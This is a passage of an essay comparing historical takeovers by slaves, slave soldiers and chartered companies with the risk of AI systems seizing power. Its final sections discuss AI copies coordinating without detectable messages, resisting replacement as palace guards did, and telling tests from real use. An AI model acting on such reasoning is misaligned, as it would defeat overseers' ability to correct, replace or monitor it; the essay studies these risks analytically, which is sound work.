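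The slaves who revolted had become a trained army with experienced officers. In 1802 Napoleon sent tens of thousands of soldiers to take back the colony, but yellow fever killed most of them and war with Britain cut off the survivors. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

Jamaica, a few hundred kilometres away, is the best comparison. It also grew sugar, and enslaved people there outnumbered whites by about ten to one. In 1760 rebels planned a large rising, but those in one northern parish began in April and those in the west only in late May, so British forces could fight them separately. The Maroons, communities descended from escaped slaves, had signed treaties promising to help suppress revolts, and a Maroon marksman shot the rebel leader Tacky. The Royal Navy also supported the planters.

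The rising of December 1831 began as a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, wanted slaves to refuse to return to the sugar estates after Christmas unless the owners paid them wages. The harvest was about to start, which gave the strikers a lot of leverage. Up to 60,000 of Jamaica's roughly 300,000 slaves took part, and the strike soon turned into a war. The militia and army defeated the rebels within weeks. The rebels had killed fourteen white people, and the authorities executed more than 300 slaves, including Sharpe.

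Even so, the revolt helped convince people in Britain that slavery could not continue safely. In 1833 the Parliament elected after the Reform Act voted to abolish slavery and to pay the owners £20 million in compensation. The strikers won something, but through the decision of a distant government that didn't depend on sugar for its survival.

In ancient Sparta, the *helots* farmed the citizens' land. Herodotus wrote that seven of them accompanied each Spartan citizen to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Sparta depended on them almost completely, but their labour also helped the citizens repress them, because citizens who never had to farm could train for war. Each year Spartan officials declared war on the helots so that killing one would not be a religious offence. After an earthquake in the 460s BC, many helots in Messenia, a conquered region to the west, rebelled and held a mountain for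 years. Sparta let those rebels leave but kept Messenia. The other Messenian helots became free about a century later, when a Theban army invaded.

This suggests that depending on others' work does not always make people weak. People who hand over their work gain time, and if they use it to keep control, as the Spartans did, the arrangement can last for centuries. But keeping control took up most of the Spartans' lives, and they could not have done it if they had spent that time at leisure.

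Rome fought three large slave wars, two in Sicily and one in Italy. The war in Italy began in 73 BC, when about seventy gladiators led by Spartacus escaped from a training school. Ancient writers put his army at 70,000 to 120,000 at its height. It defeated several Roman forces while Rome's best troops were abroad. But most of Italy's slaves, who numbered more than a million, never joined. The rebels had no port, no treasury and no allied state, so they had to keep moving to find food. Crassus defeated them in 71 BC with eight legions and crucified 6,000 prisoners along the road to Rome.

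Nearly four million people were enslaved in the American South in 1860, about a third of the slave states' population. The cotton they grew made up more than half the value of American exports. But whites had most of the guns, ran nightly patrols and could call on state and federal troops. In Virginia in 1831, Nat Turner's rebels killed about 55 white people, but the revolt lasted only around two days.

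Then the country split, and the economic value of slaves' work began to give them leverage. Hundreds of thousands escaped to the Union army during the Civil War, taking their labor from the Confederacy to its enemy. Nearly 180,000 Black soldiers, most of them former slaves, served in that army. They helped destroy slavery, but they didn't take over the government, and by 1900 southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men.

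### The guard that lost

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's slave infantry. Officials originally recruited them by taking Christian boys from the Balkans, converting them to Islam and training them to serve him. There were around 12,000 in the mid-sixteenth century. They later won the right to marry, enrol their sons and run businesses, and by the 1820s the payroll listed more than 100,000 names, many belonging to men who never fought.

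Janissaries helped depose at least five sultans between 1622 and 1807. They killed Osman II in 1622 after rumours that he meant to raise a different army, and in 1807 they helped remove Selim III, who had raised one. Each ruler weakened his position by trying to strengthen it, because the guards expected to be replaced and were still strong enough to prevent it.

Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent eighteen years on the same job. He promoted officers he could trust, enlarged the artillery and won over the senior religious scholars, who had often supported the Janissaries. In June 1826 he announced a new drilled force. When the Janissaries mutinied, loyal gunners shelled their barracks with the scholars' blessing. Mahmud's forces killed thousands of men, and he abolished the corps.

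By then the Janissaries were also less useful. They had fought badly against Greek rebels, while the modernised army of Egypt's governor had fought well. Mahmud could do without them, and he had somebody else to carry out the order. A minister who wants to disconnect an uncooperative tax system also needs to be able to do without it and to have somebody else who can carry out the order.

### What separated the takeovers from the failures?

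| Case | Numbers | Economic need for the group | Arms | Organisation | Divisions among the masters | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarra, 861–870 | About 19,000 besiegers in 865; an empire of tens of millions | Low; the army was a huge expense | Main army near the court | Regiments, with feuding officers | Princes competed for the throne | Soldiers chose caliphs; the dynasty survived |
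| Egypt, 1250 | About 1,000 of al-Salih's mamluks; a few million Egyptians | Low | Egypt's best troops | Shared barracks and training | New sultan against his father's men | Mamluks ruled until 1517 |
| Franks, 656–751 | One family and its followers | High, for running royal estates | Own followers, then the whole army | A family that kept the office | Rival kingdoms and child kings | The mayor became king |
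| Bengal, 1757–1765 | About 3,000 troops at Plassey; over 20 million Bengalis | Moderate; the Company brought silver | Private army | Officers, accounts and credit | General and bankers turned on the nawab | Company ruled until 1858 |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Nearly 500,000 slaves; about 60,000 free people | Very high | Few at first; later from Spain and France | Plantation networks, then an army | Civil war and rival empires | Independent Haiti |
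| Sparta's helots | Several for each citizen | Very high | Few | Strongest in Messenia | Few until Sparta's defeat in 371 BC | Thebes freed Messenia |
| Jamaica, 1760 and 1831 | About ten slaves for each white person | Very high | Few guns | Regional plots; later Baptist chapels | Few on the island; Britain divided by 1831 | Revolts failed; Parliament ended slavery |
| Roman slave wars | 70,000–120,000 with Spartacus | High | Captured and homemade | An army without a base | Few, against slaves | Rome won all three |
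| US South, to 1865 | Nearly 4 million slaves, a third of the population | Very high | Almost none before the war | Local, under heavy patrols | Few until secession in 1860–61 | Union victory ended slavery |
| Janissaries, 1622–1826 | 12,000, later over 100,000 on the payroll | Low | Main infantry for centuries | Permanent corps | Rival princes and courtiers | Deposed sultans; destroyed in 1826 |

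Slaves supplied much of the labour that their masters lived on in Saint-Domingue, Sparta, Jamaica, Rome and the American South, but they took power only in Saint-Domingue. In the section's five other cases, the group controlled soldiers, administration or revenue, and each time gained at least temporary power over its ruler, although most of these groups were tiny. Saint-Domingue fits this pattern too, because the slaves there had been a majority for generations but won only after they had an army.

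This pattern is partly circular, because having the only army near the palace is very close to having power. It is still evidence against the usual story about machines, in which they take over because there are so many of them and they do all the work. On this evidence, a few thousand machines guarding the government would be more dangerous than millions doing farm work.

Control of armed force is often not enough to bring about a takeover either. Nearly every modern army could overthrow its government, and most never try. Classical Athens used a few hundred Scythian slaves, armed with bows, to keep order in its assembly. They never tried to run the city, where thousands of citizens had their own weapons and were used to fighting together.

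Divisions among the masters seem to matter about as much as weapons. They appear in every takeover, and slavery in the American South ended when the masters' country split. But with hindsight, a historian can nearly always find an earlier quarrel, and Rome was also divided in 73 BC, when Spartacus began the revolt that it later crushed. The comparison of Saint-Domingue with Jamaica is stronger evidence because the two colonies were so alike in other ways, though yellow fever and the distance from France complicate it.

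Ten hand-picked cases can't settle much, but Blaydes and Chaney (2013) studied rulers more systematically. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* compared how long monarchs stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but afterwards Christian kings lasted increasingly long compared with Muslim sultans. Egypt under the mamluks had about fifty rulers in 267 years, while England had thirteen kings over the same period.

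Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised armies. A European king got his soldiers through local lords, so he had to bargain with them, and the limits they placed on him made his rule more stable. A sultan who imported slave soldiers didn't need local notables, so those notables had little to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this may explain why the Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced a king in 1688 and limited the next one's powers, happened in England and not Egypt.

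Their evidence shows correlation more clearly than causation. The rules of inheritance also differed. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European monarchs were much safer where the eldest son inherited. A sultan with many sons and no fixed heir left plenty of candidates for a coup. *Feudalism as a contested concept*, a blog essay that praises the study, points out another problem, that historians dispute what "feudalism" was. If medieval lords and kings had many kinds of relationship, "feudal institutions" may be too broad a category to treat as a cause.

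If Blaydes and Chaney are right, though, slave soldiers made the ruler less secure, because they could kill him, and made everyone else weaker, because he no longer needed their help to fight. The second effect also underlies the worry about oil states and automated armies, where oil or machines reduce a ruler's dependence on his people, as imported soldiers did several centuries earlier.

### Ruling through the old state

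Most of the groups that gained power kept the existing system of government. The soldiers at Samarra always chose another member of the Abbasid family. The Janissaries replaced one Ottoman prince with another. In Egypt, al-Salih's officers first gave the throne to his widow, then had a child from the old dynasty share it with one of their own commanders. In 1261 they installed an Abbasid caliph in Cairo, who had almost no power but could make their rule look lawful.

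New rulers had good reason to keep familiar officials and rule under familiar names, because they needed taxes and people were more likely to pay when both were familiar. A rebel slave in Sicily in the 130s BC even had himself crowned as Antiochus, after the kings of Syria, where he came from.

Slaves who gained power did not usually abolish slavery either. The mamluks depended on it more than their old masters had, because a mamluk's son could not normally become a mamluk, so each generation had to buy the next. This rule was meant to stop a hereditary nobility from forming, but Blaydes argues in later work that it slowly undermined the system. Officers who couldn't pass on their rank took resources from the state instead, and much state land ended up in religious endowments and other partly private forms of ownership.

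Haiti is the main exception, since its people destroyed both slavery and French rule. But even there, Louverture ordered many former slaves to stay on the plantations for a share of the crop, because he wanted sugar and coffee to pay for his army. His constitution of 1801 made him governor for life.

In most of these cases, only a ruler and his circle lost power, because nobody else had much of it. The events of 1250 may have changed very little for a peasant outside Cairo, who paid taxes to one set of armed men before and another afterwards. Taking power from a modern electorate would be a different kind of loss, so these cases give only indirect evidence about it.

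### How much of this applies to machines?

Some features of software would make a takeover easier than it was for any of these groups. A sultan had to buy each boy and train him for years, whereas copying a trained system takes minutes. Copies are also more alike than soldiers are. Near the end of his life, al-Salih wanted some of his mamluks to murder his brother. Most refused, but four agreed. Among a thousand copies of one system, either nearly all would agree or nearly all would refuse. This could protect people from a tyrant if the system was decent. But if one copy would join a revolt, the rest probably would too, and nobody would need to risk recruiting them.

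Coordination would also be easier for machines. The Jamaican rebels of 1760 had no quick way to learn what was happening on the other side of the island, and their revolt failed because the risings came about seven weeks apart. Connected machines could act within the same second. Their owners might be able to read their messages, but identical systems might not need to send any, because each could predict what the others would do.

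Machines are also likely to do the jobs that mattered most in these cases. Governments have obvious reasons to use them as soldiers, administrators and tax assessors, since they are cheap and have no family ties to the opposition. Al-Mu'tasim bought Turkish soldiers for much the same reason. The imaginary tax office that can't function without its AI system has given up something like the right to collect taxes that the emperor gave the East India Company in 1765.

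The Company is also the closest parallel because it was an artificial entity with a purpose written in a charter, and it could gain an empire without any single person in it wanting one. But people still made all its decisions, and its officers wanted fortunes. Clive took an enormous fortune home.

The main weakness of the comparison is that these people had wishes of their own before anyone trained them for anything, while a machine might have none. The Turks at Samarra wanted their pay, the mayors of the palace wanted a throne for their children, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue wanted to be free. Stories about rebellious robot slaves tend to leave out this difference.

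One motive for palace coups might still carry over to AI. Al-Mutawakkil, Turanshah, Osman II and Selim III all lost power after trying to curb or replace the men who guarded them, and developers replace AI models all the time. By Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee robot, a model with lasting aims would have a reason to resist being replaced, but a model without them would lack this motive, the most common trigger for a palace coup. The analogy is therefore only as strong as the case that training produces lasting aims, and that case can't rest on history.

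The mamluk system was an attempt to design soldiers, which weakens the objection that machines are designed and slaves were not. It took children away from every other loyalty, trained them for years and selected the best. It seems to have produced good soldiers who were loyal to the wrong thing, which the sultans discovered only when the throne changed hands.

Developers have much better tools than a sultan did. They can test an AI system a thousand times to see how it would behave, look for warning signs inside it and retrain it if it fails. Al-Salih couldn't test what his officers would do to his son after his death. This is an advantage as long as the system can't tell a test from real use. Developers can also avoid the most dangerous arrangement, in which one kind of system guards everything and no other force could stop it. Mahmud II succeeded against the Janissaries because he had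 gunners from outside their corps.

Caliphs with slave soldiers escaped many of the limits that their subjects might have put on them, but they still had to fear their guards, as the fate of al-Mutawakkil shows. If designers succeed in building machines that always obey their owner, a ruler with an army of them would escape those limits without having to fear the army.
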